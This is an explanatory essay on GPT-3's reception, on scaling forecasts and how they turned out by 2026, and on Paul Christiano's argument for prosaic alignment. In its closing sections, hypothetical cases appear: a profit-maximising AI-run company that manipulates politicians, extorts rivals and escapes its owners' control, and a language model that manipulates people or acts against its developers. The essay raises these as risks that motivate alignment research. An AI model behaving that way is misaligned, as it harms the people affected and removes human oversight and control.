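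More surprisingly, larger models were also better at using those examples. On LAMBADA, the last-word test on which GPT-2 had scored 63 per cent, adding examples to the prompt lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 43 to 22 per cent and raised the largest model's from 76 to 86. In the symbol task, the model had to restore a word that had a random punctuation mark or space inserted between its letters. GPT-3 succeeded 8 per cent of the time with only an instruction, 45 per cent with one example and 67 per cent with a hundred. Web pages seldom contain such puzzles, so the model had probably learned at least part of the task from the prompt.

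OpenAI had not given the network any special mechanism for learning from examples. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that participants at a workshop on GPT-3 found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from more parameters and data. The result was not a complete surprise, since Brown and colleagues credit Alec Radford, first author of the GPT-2 paper, with first showing that language models can learn this way.

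The old architecture made the result better evidence about scale. If OpenAI had added a memory system or a new training method, a sceptic could have credited the improvement to that. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen called the design obsolete and took GPT-3's performance as a low estimate of what a network of that size could do. He had expected further scaling to become hard to justify at around 100 billion parameters, because results from several other large models suggested that the curves were already bending. GPT-3 was nearly twice that size, and he saw no bend. Brown and colleagues were slightly more cautious and thought their graph of loss against compute perhaps showed a small bend.

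### "A disappointing paper"

The most detailed early criticism came from nostalgebraist (2020), a pseudonymous blogger with experience in machine learning who had built a chatbot on GPT-2 and written admiringly about transformers. In "GPT-3: a disappointing paper", written within days of the release, he argued that GPT-2 had already shown that larger transformers do surprising things, and that GPT-3 showed the same thing at a larger scale.

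He was also unimpressed by few-shot learning as a tool. In his own work, he got better results by spending a few days preparing a labelled dataset than he could get without one. He thought GPT-3's curve on many individual tests had nearly flattened while still well below the fine-tuned systems.

His more interesting objection was that nobody knew how the examples in the prompt helped the model. Brown and colleagues gave it 50 solved sums before each arithmetic question. If it had learned addition during training, it should need only one or two to identify the task. If it was instead working out the rules of addition from the prompt, it had a general ability to reason about unfamiliar systems, which would be astonishing in a language model. He suggested testing this with a fake arithmetic in which the plus sign meant something else. Brown and colleagues acknowledged the same uncertainty. They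 thought the model must have learned translation in training, but that it might be learning to unscramble words from the prompt.

nostalgebraist thought the paper had neglected its best evidence. Brown and colleagues had given GPT-3 definitions of invented words, such as "farduddle", meaning to jump up and down really fast, and asked for a sentence using each one. Developmental linguists study this skill in children, and Gary Marcus had focused on it when he criticised GPT-2. GPT-3 produced plausible sentences every time, but the paper reports only five attempts.

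The replies to his post on LessWrong, a forum where many people interested in AI risk write, were mostly about what the paper implied for larger models. Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that it had confirmed the prediction that scaling would continue to work. Many people had heard this prediction, but they could reasonably suspect a catch until someone tried it at this size. dxu listed eight tests on which scores had stayed flat or erratic in the smaller models and then risen, and argued that scores that still looked flat might also rise in larger models.

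nostalgebraist looked at the graphs again and decided that the supposed jumps were indistinguishable from noise. For some of the tests this is a fair complaint. One of them has only 56 questions, so a few lucky guesses can move the score by several points. But noise can't explain the arithmetic results, which rest on 2,000 problems for each type of sum, or the hardest round of ANLI, where GPT-3 was about seven points above chance and the estimated standard deviation was 1.2 points. Some low scores may also have come from poor prompts. According to a later comment in the thread, Matt Brockman closed half the gap on Word in Context by rewriting the prompt, though Brown and colleagues had tried several wordings without success.

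On 10 June, Scott Alexander published *The Obligatory GPT-3 Post* (2020), which brought this argument to the many readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex. He drew mainly on Branwen and nostalgebraist, both of whom he broadly trusted on AI. He said he was no expert and summarized the questions they had raised.

### The private beta

Outside these circles, the paper attracted little attention. OpenAI published no blog post about it, and Branwen wrote that the announcement had "sunk almost without a trace". In June the company began to let selected outsiders use the model through an API, an interface that lets other people's programs send prompts to OpenAI's computers, and in July it admitted more. Social media filled with examples. *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*, an article in MIT Technology Review, quotes the developer Arram Sabeti, who wrote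 that using it "feels like seeing the future". In February 2021 the same magazine's *Why GPT-3 is the best and worst of AI right now* reported that no AI since the chess program Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo had so captured the public imagination. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* gives July 2020 as the date when OpenAI unveiled GPT-3, although the paper came out in May.

Branwen's explanation for the difference was that nothing in the standard benchmark scores would lead a reader to expect a model that could invent jokes or write a mostly working JavaScript tutorial. He tried the beta in June and reports in *GPT-3* that the model wrote better poems than a version of GPT-2 he had fine-tuned on poetry.

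The paper could shift the views of people who already followed the argument about scale. One LessWrong commenter wrote that it had raised their confidence in scaling up language models from 60 to 90 per cent, and their probability of some sort of transformative AI within five years from about 20 to 30 per cent. The commenter didn't consider these changes large, but added that "it's changed my gut". Until then they had suspected, deep down, that some unknown limit would stop the trend.

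The API had more effect on nostalgebraist. He had assumed few-shot prompting was a way to study the model and that nobody would use it for practical work. In a later review of his own post, he wrote that the API's release "blindsided" him because it showed OpenAI meant people to use the model that way. He withdrew his claim that the GPT-3 paper was about the least interesting transformer paper imaginable and conceded that it was worth knowing what happened at such a scale, but he stood by his criticism of the few-shot results. In a follow-up, *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), he complained that everyone else seemed either too impressed by scaling or not impressed enough.

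These are only a few people's accounts, but they suggest that the paper persuaded some of those who already cared about scaling curves, while most others paid attention only once they saw the model's output. Most of them couldn't test GPT-3 themselves and saw mainly samples that others had chosen to share, which probably made it look more reliable than it was.

Academic recognition came later in the year, when NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, named Brown and colleagues' paper an outstanding paper.

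### Marcus and Davis

Many of GPT-3's admirers accepted that it was unreliable. Marginal Revolution's *The case for GPT-3* (July 2020) treats bad answers as a drawback of the model's generality and expects rapid improvement. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis saw a more basic problem, arguing in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020) that the bad answers showed GPT-3 had no idea what it was talking about. They wrote the beginnings of short stories about everyday situations and let the model continue them. In one, the narrator wants to serve dinner in the living room, but the table is wider than the doorway. In GPT-3's continuation, the narrator solves this by cutting the door in half with a table saw.

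nostalgebraist, who had been disappointed by the paper but never by the model, came to GPT-3's defence. He thought that Marcus and Davis had marked several reasonable continuations as mistakes. They objected, for example, that a character's brother had no reason to look concerned, and he asked how they could possibly know that. He also quoted their own note on how they chose the prompts. They had designed them to be difficult, and had first tried them on AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on GPT-3, and dropped the ones it answered sensibly.

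With prompts chosen in this way, Marcus and Davis could show that GPT-3 made absurd mistakes about the physical world, but not how often. Brown and colleagues had already admitted that it made such mistakes. Marcus and Davis also tested only one size of model, so they could not show whether the mistakes would become rarer as models grew, which was the point in dispute. To test that, they would have needed to give the same prompts to smaller models or wait for a larger one.

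Repeating the tests later on OpenAI's service was not a good substitute. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) describes an attempt in March 2022 to rerun some of Marcus and Davis's prompts along with other old questions. One question was about a meaningless correlation involving Donald Trump's tweets. GPT-3 had previously answered it with varied nonsense, but now gave the same sensible reply every time. The article's title suggests a suspicion that OpenAI had corrected particular answers by hand. Whether or not it had, OpenAI could change the model behind the API at any time, so a better answer in 2022 was not evidence that scale had produced it.

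## Forecasts made from GPT-3 and how they turned out

In July 2020, two months after the GPT-3 paper, Andy Jones published a post on LessWrong, *Are we in an AI overhang?* He used "overhang" to mean a period when people could build transformative AI but haven't, because nobody has realised that it is possible. When somebody tries, the result is far more capable than anyone expected. Jones worried that such a period had already begun. He thought GPT-3 would prompt companies like Google and Facebook to start projects 100 times larger, on timelines "measured in months".

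### What a larger model would cost

Jones estimated that GPT-3 cost about $5 million for computing and perhaps another $10 million for staff. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development and $20 billion on capital investment, which he rounded to $100 billion combined. He thought such a company could easily spend $1 billion on a language model once its executives expected a profit. Waymo, the self-driving car company, was already raising $2 billion at a time for a technology much further from market.

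He gave a range for the price of computing. The $5 million estimate assumed Nvidia V100 chips at $10,000 each, running at 30 trillion operations per second. About 33 of these chips make up one petaflop per second, and spreading their cost over a year gives roughly $1,000 a day. At the low end, a $1,000 gaming card could in theory do 125 trillion operations per second on circuits designed for neural networks. Eight of those would do the same work for a little under $25 a day. GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which gives the following range.

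| Price per petaflop/s-day | GPT-3 | 100 times GPT-3 | 1,000 times GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $3.6 million | $364 million | $3.6 billion |
| $25 | $91,000 | $9.1 million | $91 million |

Both prices cover only the hardware. Jones suspected that nobody could reach the lower price in practice, since otherwise someone would have built GPT-3 much sooner. But even at $364 million, a model 100 times larger would have cost less than 0.5 per cent of the three companies' combined annual spending.

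### Seven other limits

Jones then went through seven things other than money that might stop a larger model. One was a limit in the scaling laws. Kaplan and colleagues expected their formulas to break down at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, and a model 100 times larger than GPT-3 would use 364,000. Jones had no good answer, but guessed that the limit might come from the short passages in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, or that he had misunderstood it. As it turned out, loss kept falling past that point.

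He assumed that the amount of training text should grow with the square root of compute, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended two years later. A model with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute would then need about 10 trillion tokens. He didn't expect a shortage, because the world's 130 million books contain more words than that, but developers were running short of high-quality text by 2024.

GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. In a standard transformer, the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the input's length, so reading a whole novel would take a great deal of computation. Jones knew of several plausible fixes, but thought they might take longer than a few months. He was also unsure whether anyone could connect 500,000 chips into one machine, and said he didn't know enough about the subject to tell a serious obstacle from a silly one. Epoch AI, a research group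 that tracks computing trends, estimates that xAI trained its Grok 4 model in 2025 on 200,000 chips, each far faster than a V100.

The supply of chips was probably a more immediate problem. Jones estimated that GPT-3 needed hardware worth about 1 per cent of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centres. If several companies had attempted a hundredfold increase at once, they could have bought everything Nvidia made, and Nvidia could not expand production within months.

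The last two limits were commercial. No patent protects a trained model, so competition might remove the profit from building one. A larger model would also cost more to run. Jones estimated that a dollar bought about 500 pages of text from GPT-3, while a model 1,000 times larger would cost about $2 a page. He thought neither limit would stop anyone, since $2 is still very cheap for a page of writing and there was a great deal of human work to replace.

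His own list gave three reasons why a hundredfold increase might take longer than months: the length of text a model could read, networking, and the supply of chips.

### When training runs reached 100 times GPT-3

Nine months after the post, Jones called it "shrill". He still saw a substantial chance that someone would reveal a model ten times larger within 18 months, but he now thought a hundredfold increase in that time was very unlikely. He had assumed that his own reaction to GPT-3, which included changing careers, was roughly typical, but it was very unusual. He still thought companies could afford vastly larger projects, but persuading the people who controlled the budgets had proved much harder than he expected.

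Epoch AI's estimates of training compute show how long the increase took.

| Model | Published | Operations in training | Multiple of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | October 2021 | 8.6 × 10²³ | 3 |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 8 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 68 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google DeepMind) | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 160 |
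| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 120 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 1,100 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 1,600 |

By these figures, Gemini 1.0 Ultra was the first model trained with more than 100 times GPT-3's compute, 41 months after Jones's post. The exact date when a model first passed that threshold is uncertain because Epoch AI estimated Gemini's compute partly from its test scores, and such estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Llama 3.1, released four years after the post, is a safer example because Epoch could calculate its compute from the number of parameters and the amount of training text.

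Jones was therefore years off on the timing, but his cost estimates were reasonable. Epoch estimates that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet used about 116 times GPT-3's compute, and Dario Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, said the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. That is well inside Jones's range of $9 million to $364 million, although chips had improved since his forecast.

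He had also guessed that if a model 1,000 times the size of GPT-3 clearly outdid people at a wide range of paid work, investment would grow until the largest models took up a substantial share of the world economy. Otherwise, he hoped progress would slow to the pace of ordinary hardware improvement. Grok 3 passed that multiple in February 2025, but neither outcome followed. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects. The best agent's work was at least as good as a professional's on 2.5 per cent of them.

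Companies kept spending anyway. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital investment by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since GPT-4's release. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI alone committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, half of what Jones had counted for Google, Amazon and Microsoft together. The models also improved, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent on the Remote Labor Index. The same month, Epoch AI tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

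### Branwen and the arms race

Gwern Branwen was as confident as Jones that larger models would work, but in *The Scaling Hypothesis* he thought GPT-3 was unlikely to change many research strategies, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". A commenter on Jones's post asked why Google, which had invented the transformer, had not already trained something larger. Branwen answered that Google Brain cared too much about near-term products, while DeepMind expected to reach general intelligence by reproducing the brain one module at a time. He said that OpenAI had bet on scale because it could not compete with DeepMind on those terms, and that its rivals had the money to copy it but lacked "the courage of their convictions".

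For about two years the public evidence supported Branwen, since nobody announced a model anywhere near 100 times the scale of GPT-3. But according to *Is the scaling race finally on?*, DeepMind had matched or passed GPT-3 with Gopher by December 2020 and published the result only later. Gopher took about 1.6 times as much compute as GPT-3, so this was imitation rather than an arms race, but DeepMind was less committed to its modular approach than Branwen thought.

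In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Branwen noted that DeepMind and Google Brain were now prioritizing scale. He still expected the big companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. In a later note, he calls this his most important wrong prediction. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its popularity created what Branwen calls a "Sputnik moment". Google merged its two AI laboratories and ordered them to build a competitor.

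An arms race did follow, about two and a half years after GPT-3. Jones had expected the research result to persuade executives, while Branwen had expected them to keep ignoring it. Executives instead responded to ChatGPT, a product with an enormous number of users. Branwen points out that ChatGPT was only a somewhat improved version of an existing model with a more convenient interface, and that nobody inside or outside OpenAI foresaw the reaction.

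### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy had been working on a more formal version of the same reasoning since May 2019, a year before GPT-3. She posted her draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*, in September 2020. Jones had asked how much larger a model companies could afford, and Cotra also tried to estimate how large a model they would need. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she defined transformative AI as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

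Her starting point was the human brain, as Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. She estimated how much computation the brain does and supposed that a transformative model would need to do about as much. She then estimated what it would take to train a neural network of that size. In simplified form:

training compute = F × H × E

F is the number of operations the model performs per second of experience, and E is the number of training examples, which she took from scaling laws. H is the effective horizon, the amount of experience the model needs before training can score what it did. For a language model, H is about one second, because training scores every token. If a model could learn to do science only by completing hour-long tasks, H would be 3,600 seconds, and training on the same number of examples would take 3,600 times as much computation.

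Cotra didn't know the right horizon, so she spread her probability over several. She also included other anchors, such as an estimate of all the computation that animal brains performed during evolution. She lowered the compute requirement each year to allow for better algorithms, then projected the price of computing and companies' willingness to spend to estimate when they could afford the training run. She assigned an 80 per cent chance to the methods of 2020 being enough, given a large but not astronomical amount of compute, which was close to putting a probability on the strong scaling hypothesis. Her overall forecast was about a 15 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036 and an even chance by about 2050.

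She estimated that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ operations in 2020, a price of about $860 per petaflop/s-day, near the top of Jones's range. She later decided that a dollar had bought nearly ten times as much, which lowers the price to about $90.

In 2022 Cotra revised her forecast for transformative AI to 35 per cent by 2036 and 50 per cent by about 2040. Her odds for 2036 rose from 0.18 to 0.54, so she was treating what she had learned as about three times more likely if transformative AI arrived by then than if it did not. Only part of this was news about AI. Her main reason was that she had lowered the bar from a model that could do nearly all the work of a remote scientist to one that could automate most machine-learning research, since the resulting systems could help to build the rest. Programming also breaks into short tasks more easily than most science does, which favours short horizons.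 The continued success of scaling made a smaller difference because she had already assumed it. She also admitted to social pressure towards shorter timelines, as people around her often told her that hers were too long and hardly ever that they were too short.

Alexander scored Cotra's report in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), using John Crox's comparison of the original assumptions with Epoch AI's data and projections. Cotra had been close on spending and the price of computing, but she had greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. She assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30 per cent more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200 per cent. Effective compute, which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of its use, grew 10.7-fold a year, while her assumptions implied 3.6-fold. Alexander says the forecast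 had to cover roughly twelve orders of magnitude. Growth of that size, a trillionfold, takes about 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one.

The mistake came mostly from a single study, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 70 per cent a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers could not optimise directly for a system that nobody had built. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on difficult tasks than on easy ones like AlexNet's. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other, and nostalgebraist had criticised it for relying on one paper.

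With Epoch's numbers, Tom Davidson's 2023 update of the model gives 2030 instead of 2043 for artificial general intelligence. Alexander thinks this suggests Cotra's method was sound, since 2030 agrees with what many forecasters now expect. This agreement is only limited evidence, because those forecasters could be wrong too. He can check the inputs, though, and most of them were good.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* includes the objection that a date estimate with so many caveats is useful in private, but that she should not have published it. More recent forecasters have mostly stopped using the brain as their starting point. The AI Futures Model, described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), originally relied on measurements of the longest programming tasks AI can complete, based on how long they would take a person.

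### The sceptics' forecasts

nostalgebraist, who had found the GPT-3 paper disappointing, made his own predictions in *larger language models may disappoint you*. He accepted that loss would keep falling and that a model with a low enough loss would have most human abilities. His disagreement was about speed. The important abilities might depend on the last tiny fraction of the loss, in which case no affordable increase in scale would reach them. He expected larger models to be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate routine work with language, but would remain weak at abstract reasoning, and little would come of what reasoning they had.

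He was right that they would have a large impact, but the prediction about reasoning looks badly wrong in 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, December 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than mathematicians had resolved between 1992 and 2025. In November 2026 AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

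In fairness to nostalgebraist, the developers of these systems also trained them to reason, rather than only making GPT-3 larger. He had anticipated why that might help in another part of his essay. He argued that prompting is a poor way to find out what a language model can do, because the model is trained to produce plausible continuations, and many of those contain mistakes. He compared a fairer test to putting food at the end of a maze, since an agent will use an ability if it is rewarded for doing so. Fine-tuning had already brought the much smaller BERT-Large roughly level with GPT-3 on most tasks, so either GPT-3 had abilities that prompts did not bring out, or most of its extra size was wasted. He published the essay as an unfinished draft months after writing it, and said he no longer fully endorsed all of it.

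The LessWrong writer delton137 made a more basic objection in *How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, from early 2022. He suspected that transformers, like other deep networks, mainly interpolate, filling in the gaps between examples they have seen. He argued that a network trained on points from the curve y = x² can fit the curve where it has data but will never learn the rule that extends it further, and science depends on such rules. GPT-3 had scored 35 per cent on conceptual physics questions at about high-school level, where guessing would score 25 per cent.

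He also cited an experiment with Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules decide which squares on a grid are filled at the next step. Jacob Springer and Garrett Kenyon built a small network that could have reproduced the rules exactly with the right parameters, but training it on more than a million examples did not produce those parameters. Networks with more parameters than the task needed did better, so the experiment also gives a reason to build larger networks.

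A proof that solves an open problem is hard to describe as interpolation between known examples, unless the term is so broad that it also covers what human mathematicians do. djbinder's analysis also found no support for the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which might have suggested a lucky search. delton137 also forecast that a completely different architecture would soon replace the transformer, and named several candidates, including networks built without attention. In a 2025 note, Branwen describes such networks as competitive in research but still inferior, and says nobody uses them in practice.

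### Scale or new methods

The success of AI in 2026 does not by itself show that scale produced it, because developers have also changed how models are trained and used. GPT-3 learned only by predicting text. Developers first added training on human preferences, a method OpenAI and DeepMind had worked on in 2017, so that a model would answer a request instead of simply continuing it. Later they applied reinforcement learning to problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming, which strengthens whatever reasoning led to a correct answer. They also let models write out long chains of reasoning before replying, and connected them to tools such as web browsers and code editors so that they could work as agents over many steps.

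The philosopher Toby Ord argues that these additions changed where progress comes from. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, *Toby Ord on graphs AI companies would prefer you didn't (fully) understand* (2025), he compares pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, to sending an employee through school and university. Inference, or running the finished model, is the time the employee then spends on a job. Until 2024 companies mostly gave their models more education, and then they began to give them more time. Ord was never very impressed by the scaling laws, because each halving of the error takes so much compute. He accepts that people noticed much larger gains than the change in loss would suggest, and that each roughly seventyfold increase in compute, from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from there to GPT-4, felt like a real advance.

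Ord's main example of inference scaling is a preview of OpenAI's o3 model, which solved about 80 per cent of a set of visual puzzles, compared with about 20 per cent for its predecessor, o1. For each puzzle, o3 made 1,024 separate attempts and gave the most common answer. The attempts at a single puzzle produced as much text as the Encyclopaedia Britannica and cost over $1,000. Since o3 had used about a thousand times as much compute as o1, Ord thought the results were consistent with o3 being no more efficient.

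Ord cites reports that OpenAI was disappointed with GPT-4.5 as evidence that pre-training had stopped producing worthwhile gains. He says the model used ten times as much compute as GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates only about three times as much, which would make a modest improvement less surprising. But Epoch inferred that number from the model's test scores, so a model with disappointing scores would get a low estimate however much compute it had used.

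Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) infers that GPT-5 probably wasn't built on a much better pre-trained model, which suggests that OpenAI saw better returns from reinforcement learning. Grok 4 was the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of as of mid-2026, but *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Some people suspect that xAI lacked its competitors' improvements in training methods. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a model with nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4 that did about as well on several benchmarks, thanks to more careful selection of its training text. Benchmarks measure only part of a model's ability, but differences like this make size alone a poor guide to it.

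Ilya Sutskever, who had done as much as anyone to make scaling OpenAI's strategy, came to a similar view. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling, and that AI was now returning to an age of research, though with much bigger computers. He did not think another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

The case for scale is that the new methods also depend on compute. Reinforcement learning needs a model to make a huge number of attempts, long reasoning takes more computation per answer, and agents multiply both. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing capacity grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, and that in 2025 it used about half of it for research and half to run models for customers. Most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Companies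 therefore also need more compute to discover better methods. When they train a smaller model more cleverly, part of the improvement comes from experiments they could not have afforded in 2020.

In the figures Alexander used, the amount of compute grew 3.6-fold a year and the efficiency of its use grew threefold. On a logarithmic scale, hardware accounts for a little over half of the total growth and better algorithms for the rest. This split is rough, because it treats the two as independent, which they are not, and because a single measure of efficiency reveals little about abilities that pre-training alone might never have produced.

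Growth in compute has slowed somewhat since the years just after GPT-4. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* shows that the capacity to run agents has grown faster, by 4.6-fold in a year. The supply of text limits pre-training more than compute does. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* projects that a leading model in 2031 will use 11 times as much pre-training compute as one in 2028, but will have only a fifteenth of the ideal amount of training data, compared with a quarter in 2028. It projects a smaller improvement from 2028 to 2031 than from 2026 to 2028.

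Training a model with the compute of 2026 but only the methods of 2020 would distinguish between the two explanations, but nobody has done it, and companies have no reason to pay for it. Still, Branwen and the GPT-3 paper had both expected developers to add reinforcement learning, which was already decades old, and the systems that now prove theorems are still large transformers trained by gradient descent. The record to 2026 therefore counts against the idea that text prediction alone would be enough, and in favour of Christiano's broader idea that engineers could get very far without a new theory of intelligence. Sutskever's doubt is about how much further present methods can go. The economy is not yet doubling every two and a half years, and those methods may or may not be enough to get there.

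## The case for aligning the AI methods already in use

If present methods may be enough to build transformative AI, alignment researchers have a reason to work on those methods directly. Paul Christiano made this argument in his November 2016 essay "Prosaic AI alignment", three and a half years before GPT-3. He was then finishing a doctorate in learning theory, the mathematical study of what algorithms can learn from data. He later ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI (Filan, 2021).

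### Christiano's argument

Christiano had a rough design in mind for prosaic AGI, meaning AGI that needs no new theory of intelligence. A large neural network would do the thinking that people do quickly. Engineers would connect it to simple mechanisms such as memory and attention, and train the whole system with some form of reinforcement learning. Prosaic alignment is research on making such a system do what people intend.

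He put the chance of prosaic AGI at only "more than 10 per cent". He knew of no convincing argument against it, and over the previous thirty years learning algorithms with plenty of compute and data had done surprisingly well compared with programs that relied on an understanding of how to think. He also thought that someone asked in 1990 to write down a concrete way AGI might work could easily have given a 10 to 20 per cent chance to the same group of designs.

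Even so, he thought prosaic AGI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research. One reason was that AGI could come sooner if it needs no new theory. Christiano guessed that an hour of alignment work was perhaps ten times more important if AI arrived within 15 years, because people would have done less of the work by then. As a rough illustration, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that AGI is prosaic and early, and a 90 per cent chance that it is neither. Multiplying the first case by ten gives 1.0 against 0.9, so slightly more than half of the effort should go to the unlikely case. Christiano also expected some of the work to be useful even if AGI did need a new idea, since the rest of the system would probably use many of the same techniques.

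Christiano's example of what could go wrong is a company run entirely by software trained by reinforcement learning to maximise profit. It might make cheaper goods than its human competitors, but it might also manipulate politicians and extort its rivals. The shareholders would do well as long as they controlled its computers and reward signal, and the law could restrain it while it was weak. Eventually such companies might become more powerful than both their owners and the police. Developers could restrict what their systems do, but anyone who ignored the restrictions would gain an economic advantage. Christiano thought humanity would probably cope, but he found the risk of disaster unacceptable.

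Christiano argued against waiting to work on alignment until somebody knows what AGI looks like. Prosaic AGI, by his definition, needs no new ideas about intelligence, so building it would not supply any. Developers would learn which design worked, along with many engineering details and some experimental results. He thought this might make alignment researchers several times more efficient, but would not give them a solution if they had no idea how to proceed. In 2016 a programmer could already write code that might, with enough compute and adjustment, produce superhuman reinforcement learning, but nobody could write even speculative code of that kind for alignment. Developers who suddenly had prosaic AGI would therefore have to wait for a research project of unknown length, while their competitors might not wait.

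### How much it helps to know the design

Christiano thought that most alignment proposals depended only weakly on details such as the architecture or the exact training method. He also gave an upper limit on how much ignorance of those details could matter:

greatest speed-up from knowing the design = 1 / (probability of the likeliest design)

Suppose every possible design needs a completely different approach to alignment, and the most likely design has a probability of 25 per cent. An hour of work on that design has a one in four chance of being useful, so it is worth, on average, a quarter of an hour of work done with full knowledge. Knowing the design in advance would therefore speed up the work at most fourfold. If half of the work carried over to every other design, an hour would be worth 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or about 0.63 of an hour, and the speed-up would be only 1.6 times.

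On LessWrong, a commenter asked whether the formula should use the least likely design instead. If the field divides its effort in proportion to probability, a design with a 5 per cent chance of being right gets 5 per cent of the effort. If that design proves right, everyone can switch to it and the work goes twenty times faster. Christiano replied that he was thinking of the first extra unit of effort, which should go to the most likely design and loses only as much expected value as the formula gives. He agreed that an unlucky researcher might accomplish far less. The commenter accepted this for one person but said a group would want to cover several designs to reduce the risk.

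Christiano's limit concerns the average result of well-chosen work, while the commenter's concerns the worst case. Covering several designs also reduces the average share of effort that goes into the right one. If one design has a 25 per cent chance of being right and five others have 15 per cent each, a field that divides its effort in proportion to probability is certain to have somebody working on the right design, but it puts an average of 17.5 per cent of its effort there, compared with 25 per cent if everyone works on the likeliest.

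The formula works only if researchers can list the possible designs and assign them probabilities, so the argument depends on AGI being prosaic. The formula also leaves out the benefit of experimenting on a real system, and no general-purpose system existed in 2016.

### What GPT-3 changed

GPT-3 gave researchers such a system and made Christiano's first premise more likely. His argument needed only a 10 per cent chance of prosaic AGI. By 2020 Ajeya Cotra thought there was an 80 per cent chance that existing methods would be enough, given sufficient compute. In July 2021 Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who later joined Anthropic, wrote on LessWrong that researchers might never have the chance to try anything other than prosaic alignment, and that they might have little time to do it.

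But GPT-3 learned by predicting text, whereas Christiano had assumed reinforcement learning, in which the obvious danger is a badly chosen reward, as with the boat that circled a lagoon to collect points. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who wrote the Alignment Newsletter in a personal capacity, drew the lesson in issue 156 (2021) that if the scaling hypothesis is right, the training objective influences what a model is like much less than the data does. Researchers who analysed the reward function would then have trouble predicting how real systems behave.

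Shah expanded on the argument in the comments. A company that wants a competitive model will use the huge supply of nearly free text, so any practical alignment method has to work with a model pre-trained on it. The choice of objective contains perhaps tens of bits of information, while the dataset contains millions, so most of the differences between trained models must come from the data. He also argued that next-word prediction alone would produce an aligned model if the dataset were a large body of text written by a model that was already aligned. This isn't a usable method, because it requires an aligned model to begin with, but it suggests how much the choice of text could accomplish.

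One reply compared training objectives to programming languages. A programmer can write any program in either of two languages, but a given program may be far easier to write in one. Similarly, two objectives might both allow an aligned model, but one might make it much more likely. Shah conceded that his argument did not rule this out, though he still believed the objective hardly mattered.

Shah also thought it was wrong to assume that a language model is trying to predict the next word. A model with this goal might manipulate people into becoming more predictable. But developers could have trained a very similar model to fill in missing words instead, and the same reasoning would give that model a different goal and different behaviour. Because the two models would be nearly identical, at most one of these accounts could be right. Another commenter concluded that nobody knows what such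 a model would try to do, if anything, and that it might still act against its developers. Shah thought this was compatible with his view. His argument makes the manipulation scenario less likely but doesn't show that the model is safe.

In *Thoughts on the Alignment Implications of Scaling Language Models*, Leo Gao (2021) went further and asked how developers could use the data to make a model easier to align. Gao belonged to EleutherAI, an online group trying to build an open model like GPT-3. He pointed out that a model can write good Wikipedia articles in more than one way. It might learn only which words tend to go together, or it might represent the things the articles describe and the people who wrote them. The outputs could be identical, but the first kind of model would fail when the world changed, and it would contain no concept of human values for researchers to find.

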